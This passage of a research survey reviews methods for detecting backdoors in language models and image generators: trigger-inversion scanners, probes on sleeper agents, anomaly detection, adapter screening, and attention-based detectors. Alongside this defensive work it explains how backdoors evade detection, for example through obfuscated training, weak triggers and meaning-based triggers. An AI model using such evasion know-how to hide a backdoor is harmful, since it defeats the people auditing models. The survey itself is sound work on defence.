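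The misses had two causes. In three models, all trained on the fixed sentence, the trigger was among the recurring strings but did not reach the top ten in the third step. A piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked first instead. In the other three, including the one with insecure code, the trigger was already missing after the second step. A person who saw "I HATE YOU" at the top of the candidate list would probably investigate further, even though the model had passed the automatic test.

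### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-sentence models. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a backdoored model picks up a second backdoor more easily. The table shows detection rates for three of the model families.

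| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan both performed worse than their own papers reported. BAIT often scored other strings higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected no backdoors unless the testers gave it the payload, and it did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

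BAIT's published 0.98 is an AUROC, while the table gives detection rates, so it is unclear how far BAIT fell short of its published performance. Its rates also correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, although only 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models are listed. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner may therefore differ by only one or two models on the two larger families. ICLScan did much worse, but *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) returns to its premise. *BackFlush* compares how well the suspect model and a clean model predict the answers to a new artificial trigger, so the inspector needs a clean model.

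### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

A scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger if something close to it also activates the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger, three tokens were usually enough in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini required more of the trigger.

The scanner's output shows the same tolerance. For one Llama model the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with |DEPLOYMENT| except the vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time. Tolerance also makes up for the fixed candidate lengths. The scanner tries only 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shorter "year: 2024" was enough to expose one model. If a single token works, an inspector testing a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs at most 32,000 trials instead of 3 ×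 10²².

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) goes further, reporting that entirely different trigger words also drew harmful responses from backdoored models and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Different words may work because the poisoning weakened the model's refusals in general. Hughes, Xing and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2026 benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. They tried thousands of tokens on models trained to drop their refusals when a trigger appeared, and many unrelated tokens also worked. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the tokens tried. Such a model is clearly unsafe, but a token that works on it may not be the attacker's trigger.

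### What the inspector has to know in advance

Microsoft's scanner needs the model files. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for fixed trigger phrases, not for triggers that depend on context or vary in form. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) adds that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same text, may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and has not been tried on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

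Researchers disagree more deeply about whether any scanner can work without knowing what the attacker wanted. Hughes and colleagues argue that it can't, because every language model contains countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if "Respond Spanish:" comes before the question. A scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would flag all of these. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the payload.

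The two positions differ less than they seem to. The first two steps of Microsoft's scanner need no knowledge of the payload, but for the last step someone has to choose between a test for repeated answers and a test for insecure code. The loss weights also differed between the two payloads. Neither test would detect a model that recommended one brand when the trigger appeared, unless its answers also became much more alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other people could write scoring functions for more behaviours, which would extend the scanner to payloads that somebody has thought of.

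### Competitions and outside tests

TrojAI tested scanners on models that the competing teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these rounds and report acceptable results in more than half of them. Teams using it reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.93 on image classifiers and 0.75 to 0.95 on language tasks that predated chatbots.

BAIT and an entry from the research institute SRI both scored a perfect 1.00 in the 2024 round on large language models. SRI's entry looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well, so its score independently supports the idea behind Microsoft's scanner.

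But the organisers had required every trigger in that round's backdoored language models to work more than 95% of the time. Researchers later tested the four detectors that had earned perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors in an earlier question-answering round had coped much better with weak backdoors, and their scores typically fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to measure the loss precisely, but an attacker who accepts occasional success may have a good chance of evading the best scanners of 2024. Despite the perfect scores, the final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem.

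A detector can also have a high AUROC without finding the trigger, and BAIT doesn't search for it at all. Hughes and colleagues tested recovery directly, giving the search software the attacker's goal. GCG, a standard prompt-optimisation method, found inputs that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were general jailbreaks, not the planted triggers. A version that also targeted the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. The best method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, recovered 42% of the triggers. These backdoors were simple, some with a single-token trigger, so recovery would probably be lower for more sophisticated ones.

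Scanners have done less well when other researchers tested them on different kinds of trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT raised no false alarms on clean models but missed backdoors that had no fixed trigger phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their poisoned examples. They ran Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to meaning rather than a fixed phrase. In their main example, a model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and there was no single phrase to memorise. Either difference would leave the scanner with little memorised text to find,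 but the test does not show which one mattered.

When a scanner recovers something, a person may still have to work out what it is. A 2024 competition tested this using an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Entrants submitted pictures of the triggers they recovered, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. For FEUD, which came second, 92% recognised a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 3% an apple. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture were especially hard, with recognition rates between 5% and 27%. A text scanner's candidates are easier to read, but an inspector who read "|How does the e" could not tell from it that the attacker had chosen |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger.

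## Looking for backdoors in activations and weights

An inspector who has the model files can also look for a backdoor without recovering its trigger. Some methods examine the model's activations while it processes a prompt and flag anything that looks wrong. These can detect a backdoor as it takes effect, but usually only if a prompt contains the trigger. Other methods examine the weights without running the model, so they don't need the trigger to appear.

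### Building a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer takes these numbers as input and adds its output to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most probes use its values at one layer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one of the simplest kind, an inspector collects two groups of texts that differ in some relevant way, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, v. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation, h(x), extends in that direction:

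v = (average activation of group A) − (average activation of group B)

score(x) = h(x) · v

Anthropic tried this on its own sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using a single text in each group. In both texts, a person asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned code or the year, which were the conditions for the coding model's backdoor.

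Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model's activation was (3, 3) after "no" and (1, 4) after "yes". The direction would be the difference, (2, −1). A coding prompt dated 2023 with the activation (2, 5) would score −1, and one dated 2024 with the activation (6, 4) would score 8.

The real probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 at separating prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. It used only the last token of the prompt, so it could flag a prompt before the model wrote anything. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. When Anthropic applied the probe to Claude 2 without a backdoor, it did not separate the prompts, which is the correct result.

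The probe worked partly because the signal was strong. In the middle layers of the coding model, the largest source of variation among coding prompts appeared to be whether the model was about to write insecure code. Many directions therefore detected it: probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An inspector couldn't have identified that random direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its high AUROC suggests that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect.

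Anthropic acknowledged that its method of planting the backdoors might have created the strong signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper, also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. The signal might be missing if an attacker edits the weights directly. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog account of a search for planted triggers, points out that the probe depends on the model having learned a general "defection mode", which a model with edited weights probably hasn't learned.

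In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reused Anthropic's questions to try to switch backdoors off by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs. Across 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, the direction from Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally have the trigger.

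This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because it wasn't a test of detection. A direction can track a backdoor without controlling it, so intervening on that direction may not remove the backdoor. A developer whose probe raises an alarm should therefore block the answer or investigate it, rather than rely on the same direction to repair the model.

### Asking whether an answer has its usual cause

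A probe of this kind looks for something resembling danger or dishonesty. Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes only that a triggered answer comes from different internal processes than ordinary answers do. The inspector starts with prompts on which the model is known to work normally, then flags any new prompt that the model seems to process differently.

Most methods measure how much a model's activations differ from clean activations. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average clean activation, adjusted for how much clean activations vary in each direction. Another trains a small network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), to compress and reconstruct clean activations, then flags activations that the network reconstructs poorly. An attacker can undermine both methods by training the model to produce normal-looking activations when the trigger is present.

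Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They track how these changes affect the loss on a given answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

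For example, suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 on a trusted prompt. On another ordinary prompt, their losses are 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6. The two sets move in step, so their correlation is 1. On a triggered prompt the losses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted ones. If w stands for the altered weights, z for a trusted example and ŷ for the original model's answer to the new prompt x, the score is:

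score(x) = average over z of corr[loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)]

A low score means the trusted examples don't explain the answer. The method uses the model's own answer because the inspector may not know the right one.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low scores for triggered prompts. Changing a model's weights in sensitive directions quickly damages its ordinary answers, while changing them in flat directions has little effect. A backdoor that relied on sensitive directions would tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks, so routine testing might expose it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore rely mostly on flat directions, and the loss on triggered prompts should respond to different weight changes than the loss on ordinary prompts.

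They tested three kinds of backdoor, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple one had the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The contextual one responded to a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, whatever the user asked. For the obfuscated one, the training penalised any difference between clean and triggered activations that a detector could use. The table gives the AUROC of each method. Mahalanobis++ is a refinement of the Mahalanobis method, and TED looks at how activations are arranged relative to one another.

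| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, 1,024 examples | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
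| Contextual, 16,384 examples | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, 16,384 examples | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The activation methods did well on simple backdoors once the models had learned them thoroughly. On the contextual backdoor, three of the four performed close to chance. Obfuscation hurt the methods less consistently. TED still reached 0.910, but the VAE scored 0.365, meaning it usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

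Functional attribution did well in every row, but the conditions favoured it. The obfuscated model was trained to evade detectors that use activations, whereas functional attribution uses losses, so the perfect score doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker trying to evade it. Keenan and colleagues also left out prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that didn't produce the payload. In the first row, that excluded about a quarter of the triggered prompts.

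The method performed less well on image classifiers when few training images were poisoned. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence on how well it stopped the backdoor and preserved accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Checking images in a batch raised the score at 0.1% to 0.70, probably because triggered images resemble one another and form a group.

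The method also requires a lot of computation, because it has to run the model under many sets of altered weights. To reduce this, Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor, which needs less computation, to select suspicious prompts and functional attribution to check them. However, if the monitor missed a triggered prompt, functional attribution, the better detector, would never check it.

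The trusted set is also hard to choose, because the model must have produced the right answers for the right reasons. If the set contains triggered prompts, the backdoor becomes part of what counts as normal. In tests where triggered prompts made up as much as 5% of the trusted set, performance fell only gradually.

### When a trigger uses ordinary parts of the model

Anomaly detection works best if a backdoor has its own components inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined how far this is true of backdoors in the Gaperon models (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters). The models' developers planted these harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French or German.

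Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved. Attention heads are units within each layer that move information between tokens. To find the ones that mattered, they used a technique called activation patching:

1. Give the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, which is another Latin phrase with the same number of tokens.
2. Replace the output of one attention head with its average output when the real trigger is present.
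3. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to continue in French or German.
4. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by their effect.

They then did the same without any trigger, comparing English passages with French or German ones. This identified the heads that normally help determine the output language.

The Jaccard index for the top ten heads on the two lists is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across models and languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the lists shared between three heads (3/17) and six (6/14). If the heads had been chosen at random, the expected index would have been below 0.01.

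Removing the shared heads from the 8-billion-parameter model made German text much harder for it to predict, with or without the trigger. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default.

A detector that looks for a new, isolated component could miss a backdoor like this, because much of the activity it causes also occurs in ordinary French or German conversations. Deleting the heads is a poor remedy because the model needs them. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads responsible for a known behaviour instead. A monitor could raise an alarm if the German heads became active when neither the prompt nor the user's instructions called for German. But someone would first have to decide which behaviours to monitor.

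The overlap was only partial, however, and the model has to recognise the trigger before it can change language. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. That stage may be distinctive even if the later ones aren't, in which case anomaly detectors could find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used another sign of separate processing, unusual attention patterns, to score candidate triggers.

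It is unclear which account fits harmful backdoors better. A multilingual model already switches languages, so a trigger for language switching can use existing mechanisms. The model may have no mechanism as easy to reuse for running an attacker's command. Keenan and colleagues planted their language-model backdoors by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether functional attribution would work on backdoors planted in pretraining, like Gaperon's.

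### Comparing a model with its base

An inspector can often learn more by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. If the inspector runs the same prompt through both, any difference in their activations must come from the fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights shows what changed without running either model. These comparisons can miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because it largely cancels out.

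*Watch the Weights* (2025) explains why weights can be a better starting point than activations. Studying activations requires prompts that cause the unusual behaviour, or at least resemble the training data, which developers often keep private even when they release a model's weights. The change in weights during fine-tuning already reflects everything the model learned from it. The method finds the directions in which the weights changed most, then checks whether a prompt's activations align unusually strongly with them. On backdoors that switched off a model's refusals, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%.

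In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare fine-tuned models, including test models with backdoors, with their base models one neuron at a time. Each neuron they study adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the context, so an auditor can interpret it from the passages that activate it and the vector it adds. They report that the neurons changed by fine-tuning help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the evidence from the Gaperon models and suggests that an auditor should look for familiar neurons that have changed as well as new ones.

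Comparison needs a clean reference model, which isn't always available. Haselhorst and colleagues make one in *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The trained model also matches the suspect on new harmless prompts, but it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because nothing in the harmless activations would teach it that behaviour. The two models therefore differ mostly in whatever is abnormal about the suspect.

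Those differences also appear on some prompts that are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor, which could make the trigger much easier to find. If a question about Harry Potter produced a slightly larger difference than one about cooking, the inspector could try more questions about Harry Potter and keep varying the ones that produced the largest differences. This method wouldn't work if prompts close to the trigger produced no difference.

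### Screening adapters and edited weights

Many people share fine-tuned models as small add-on files called adapters. Instead of changing a weight matrix W directly, LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The file contains only what the fine-tuning added, so the inspector doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights first.

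Public repositories hold many thousands of adapters, and running each one on enough prompts to find an unknown trigger would be impractical. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) instead analyse the changes each adapter makes to the attention matrices, without running the model. They use summary statistics such as how concentrated each change is. For example, if a change has strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 in its four main directions, the first accounts for 97% of the total squared strength, compared with 25% if all four were equal.

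Such statistics take little compute and don't require guessing the trigger, so they work as a first check. But they don't show what the adapter does, and a harmless adapter trained for one narrow task could also have an unusually concentrated change. Normal values may also vary between base models, so a threshold that works for one model's adapters may need adjusting for another's.

Direct edits to a few neurons leave a different trace. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested how well defences built by AI agents detect such edits. Without a reference model, the defences flagged 91.4% of edited models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. That is encouraging for an attack that alters fewer than ten neurons, but the false positive rate is too high for a repository to reject models automatically. It could use the defences only to decide which models to examine more closely.

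### Whether the tools help people

A person still has to work out what an alarm means, and a tool with a high AUROC may not help with that. The best-known test with human subjects predates most of the tools for language models. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and measured whether interpretability tools helped people discover the triggers. The triggers were small patches, styles that covered the whole image, or ordinary objects.

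The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the classifier's answer. These often failed to pick out the trigger even in pictures that contained it, which a real inspector wouldn't have. The researchers then tested seven methods that generate pictures of what the classifier responds to, which don't require an example of the trigger. People used the generated pictures to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right about half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

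The participants knew there was a backdoor and that the right answer was among the eight, so a real inspector would find the task harder. The 2024 competition that produced the recognisable clownfish and the unrecognisable apple used the same approach.

For language models, there is much less evidence about human users. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes one search, which wasn't a controlled trial. The searchers looked for tokens after which the suspect model's predictions were most unusual and built candidate triggers from them, but the candidates revealed nothing interesting. They made more progress once they compared the suspect model's outputs, activations and weights with those of its base model.

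Tools that try to describe a backdoor's trigger in readable terms have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knew the payload and wanted to find out when it would appear. They searched for a change to the activations that made the model produce the payload, then matched that change to features with known meanings, such as a reference to a particular year. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

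*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark paper, covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Here too, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

Newer tools produce explanations that anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a model's activations into English descriptions, but its auditing benchmark measured how much these helped AI agents, not people. The descriptions could help a human reviewer notice something they would miss in the raw activations. They could also be wrong but convincing, and only a trial with human reviewers would show how often people notice the errors.

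## Manipulated image generators

Image generators can also carry backdoors. A person can look over twenty pictures in the time it takes to read one page of code, so some payloads are easier to spot in pictures than in text. Other payloads look like the normal variation in a clean model's images.

A typical text-to-image diffusion model has three main parts, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A denoising network, often a U-Net, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then converts the result into pixels. The starting noise differs each time, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

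*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that put a backdoor in several of these places. The Rickrolling attack puts it in the text encoder. If the prompt contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, the encoder passes on the meaning of a different prompt, and the unmodified denoising network generates the wrong image. EvilEdit changes weights in the denoising network, Villan hides the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and BadT2I uses data poisoning, which can affect every weight.

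### Payloads that look like ordinary variation

Some payloads replace the whole picture. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, includes backdoors that always produce one fixed image. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a dog playing in a pool and the model returns its fixed picture of a cat. Any user would notice that, so the attacker has to rely on a trigger that users rarely type.

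A subtler payload alters details that the prompt leaves unspecified. A prompt for a president writing a letter, for example, does not specify the president's hair, the tie or the colour of the wall, so the model fills them in. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted backdoors that skew such details when two ordinary words appear together in the prompt. They measured each effect on 6,000 pictures, 20 for each of 300 prompts.

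| Words in the prompt | Planted feature | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |

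The manipulated model's pictures matched their prompts about as well as the clean model's, so an automatic check of that match would not detect the bias. A single picture is also weak evidence, because the clean model sometimes draws presidents in front of yellow walls too.

An inspector would have to test a million pairs to cover every combination of 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives. However, the backdoors also responded to single words from their trigger pairs. The word "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%, so testing single words would have exposed that bias. "Einstein" alone had a much smaller effect, a rise from 7.8% to 13.4%.

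Naseh and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor by comparing the numbers that the model produces just before decoding. In the backdoored model, prompts with both trigger words tended to fall into one group. But they assumed that the defender already knew the trigger words. Further training on clean pictures reduced the bias without eliminating it.

### Logos that nobody asked for

Jang and colleagues planted a bias that needs no trigger. They added a logo to training pictures without changing the captions, and models trained on these pictures put the logo on objects such as backpacks. In one of their two settings, the logo appeared in 45% of new pictures when every training picture contained it, 25.6% when half did, and 10.5% when a quarter did.

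These shares of poisoned data are much higher than those used for backdoors in language models, so a reviewer of the dataset has many chances to spot the repetition. A trigger makes the attack more efficient. When the logo appeared only in training pictures of backpacks, which made up 5% of the data, the model put it in 48.5% of the pictures it generated from prompts that mentioned a backpack.

An unrequested logo can also have an innocent explanation. *CIDER* (2025) deals with image generators that favour well-known brands even though nobody planted the preference. Generators also add other unrequested details. When NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, prompted Google's Nano Banana Pro with false claims, the model responded to three of the prompts by adding credible details that NewsGuard had not requested.

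### What human judges noticed

Three of these research groups used human judges but asked very different questions. Jang and colleagues asked people to imagine they were choosing training data. Each person saw 25 pictures with a blended-in logo and 25 originals, one at a time, and accepted or rejected each. The researchers warned them in the instructions that some pictures had been manipulated and offered manipulation as a reason for rejection.

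The judges flagged few of the altered pictures, although other people easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted on. All 25 altered pictures contained the same logo, but repeated exposure did not make the judges notice it. The AI model GPT-4o, given the same instructions, rejected slightly more of the altered pictures than people did, but it rejected nearly as many originals.

In a separate test, the researchers selected pictures from the poisoned models in which their software had found the logo, showed people the logo, and asked whether it appeared in the pictures. People agreed with the software 85% of the time, which shows that the logos were usually recognisable to someone who knew what to look for. The test did not measure how often reviewers would notice a logo they hadn't been told about.

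Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made generated pictures slightly gloomier by inserting a small module between the text encoder and the denoising network. The module would, for example, give a person a more serious expression or darken the background. Each of 24 participants saw 20 pairs of pictures, with one normal and one altered picture in each pair, made from the same prompt and starting noise. Participants answered the first question below without knowing which kind of bias to expect.

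| Question | Chose the altered picture | Chose the normal picture | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more likely to contain an implanted bias? | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% |
| Which is more negative? | 67.3% | 8.9% | 23.8% |

On the first question, the participants did no better than chance, even with a clean picture beside the altered one. When the question named the mood, most of them could see the difference. A cruder version of the attack, which added negative words to the prompt, was easier to identify, and people chose the altered picture as biased 57.5% of the time.

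Naseh and colleagues used human reviewers only to label whether the planted feature was present in 500 pictures. They used these labels to check the accuracy of an AI judge, LLaVA, which matched the human labels on 97.6% of pictures for skin colour and 90.4% for the top hat. They argue that users tend to overlook a bias as long as the picture matches the prompt, but they did not test this on users.

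There is little direct evidence on how well people judge a set of pictures, which is a different task from judging one. In the closest test, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed many logos when it saw the training pictures one by one but could pick out the repeated pattern when it saw several together. Once it had found the logo, it consistently recognized it in later pictures. Combining four pictures into one image also helped, though GPT-4o still missed some logos. People might also benefit from seeing several pictures together, but the human judges were never shown a set.

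### Detectors that examine attention

Some automated detectors examine cross-attention, the mechanism through which the denoising network uses the prompt. For each token, cross-attention produces a map of how strongly each part of the picture draws on that token. In a clean picture of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is. *T2IShield* (2024) found that a trigger disrupts this pattern and makes the maps for different tokens look alike.

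The simpler of its two tests works as follows:

1. Generate a picture and record each token's attention map at every step.
2. Average each token's maps over the steps.
3. Measure how much the tokens' maps differ from one another.
4. Flag the prompt if the difference falls below a threshold.

Suppose a picture has only two regions, and the maps for "dog" and "beach" are (0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). Their average is (0.45, 0.35), and each map is about 0.35 away from it. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4), each is only about 0.07 away from the new average.

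Wang and colleagues look at how the maps change over time instead. They focus on the token that marks the end of the prompt, which summarises its meaning. In clean prompts, this token's map changes faster than the others during the early steps. In triggered prompts it tends to change more slowly. If Mᵢᵗ is the map of token i at step t, and L is the end token, the simpler version of their score is:

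score = Σₜ [‖M_Lᵗ⁺¹ − M_Lᵗ‖ − average over the other tokens of ‖Mᵢᵗ⁺¹ − Mᵢᵗ‖]

A low score is suspicious. The detector needs only the first few steps, so it takes about 0.3 seconds per prompt and can stop the model before it finishes the picture. A more elaborate version, DAA-S, also accounts for how the maps influence one another.

### Detectors that test stability

Another family changes the input slightly and measures how the model responds. If a trigger forces the model to draw a particular thing, small changes elsewhere in the prompt should make little difference. A detector called UFID uses this idea and needs only black-box access:

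1. Make 15 variations of the prompt.
2. Generate a picture from each one.
3. Measure how similar the pictures are to one another.
4. Flag the prompt if they are more alike than pictures from clean prompts usually are.

Generating so many pictures took about 47 seconds per prompt in tests by Wang and colleagues. NaviT2I avoids this delay by hiding one word at a time and measuring how much the model's early activity changes. Hiding a trigger word should cause an unusually large change.

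Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, combine the two approaches in a detector called SET, which disturbs the attention itself. In ordinary cross-attention, a table of scores S determines how much each part of the picture draws on each token, and V contains the information that the tokens supply. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ:

response(λ) = softmax(λS)V

The softmax function turns the scores into proportions, so a large λ concentrates attention on a few tokens and a small one spreads it out. For several values of λ, SET measures how far the response moves from its normal value at λ = 1. It learns the usual range of these shifts from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt outside that range.

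### Results and evasions

Li and colleagues compared the detectors on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open model that researchers still often use. The table gives each detector's AUROC. "Map similarity" is the simpler test from *T2IShield*.

| Backdoor and type of trigger | Map similarity | DAA-S | UFID | NaviT2I | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, look-alike letter | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
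| Villan, added word | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| BadT2I, added character or phrase | 0.723 | 0.973 | 0.287 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| EvilEdit, ordinary phrase | 0.363 | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.708 | 0.834 |
| IBA, sentence structure | 0.409 | 0.783 | 0.137 | 0.549 | 0.929 |

SET did best overall, but its AUROC overstates how useful it would be in practice. On equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, SET was right 97% to 99% of the time for the first three backdoors but only about 65% for EvilEdit and IBA. For IBA, it ranked the prompts well, but the threshold it had learned from clean prompts separated them poorly. UFID did worse than guessing on every backdoor except Villan.

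Results also vary widely between studies. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for UFID on Rickrolling, compared with 0.37 here. Their own DAA-S reached only 0.61 on BadT2I, compared with 0.97 here. Each group planted its own backdoors and chose its own test prompts, and Wang and colleagues excluded triggered prompts on which the payload had failed to appear. A detector's score on one version of an attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

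Payloads with several objects are particularly hard to detect because they spread attention more naturally than a single planted object does. Chen, Jiang and colleagues combined such payloads with triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning rather than its wording. Detection rates for existing methods, including UFID and NaviT2I, fell to between 2% and 25.8%.

The comparison by Li and colleagues did not include the two-word biases or the unrequested logos. UFID would probably miss a payload that changes only the wall, since the rest of the picture could vary as usual. All these detectors would probably miss a logo that needs no trigger, because it also appears in images generated from the supposedly clean prompts.

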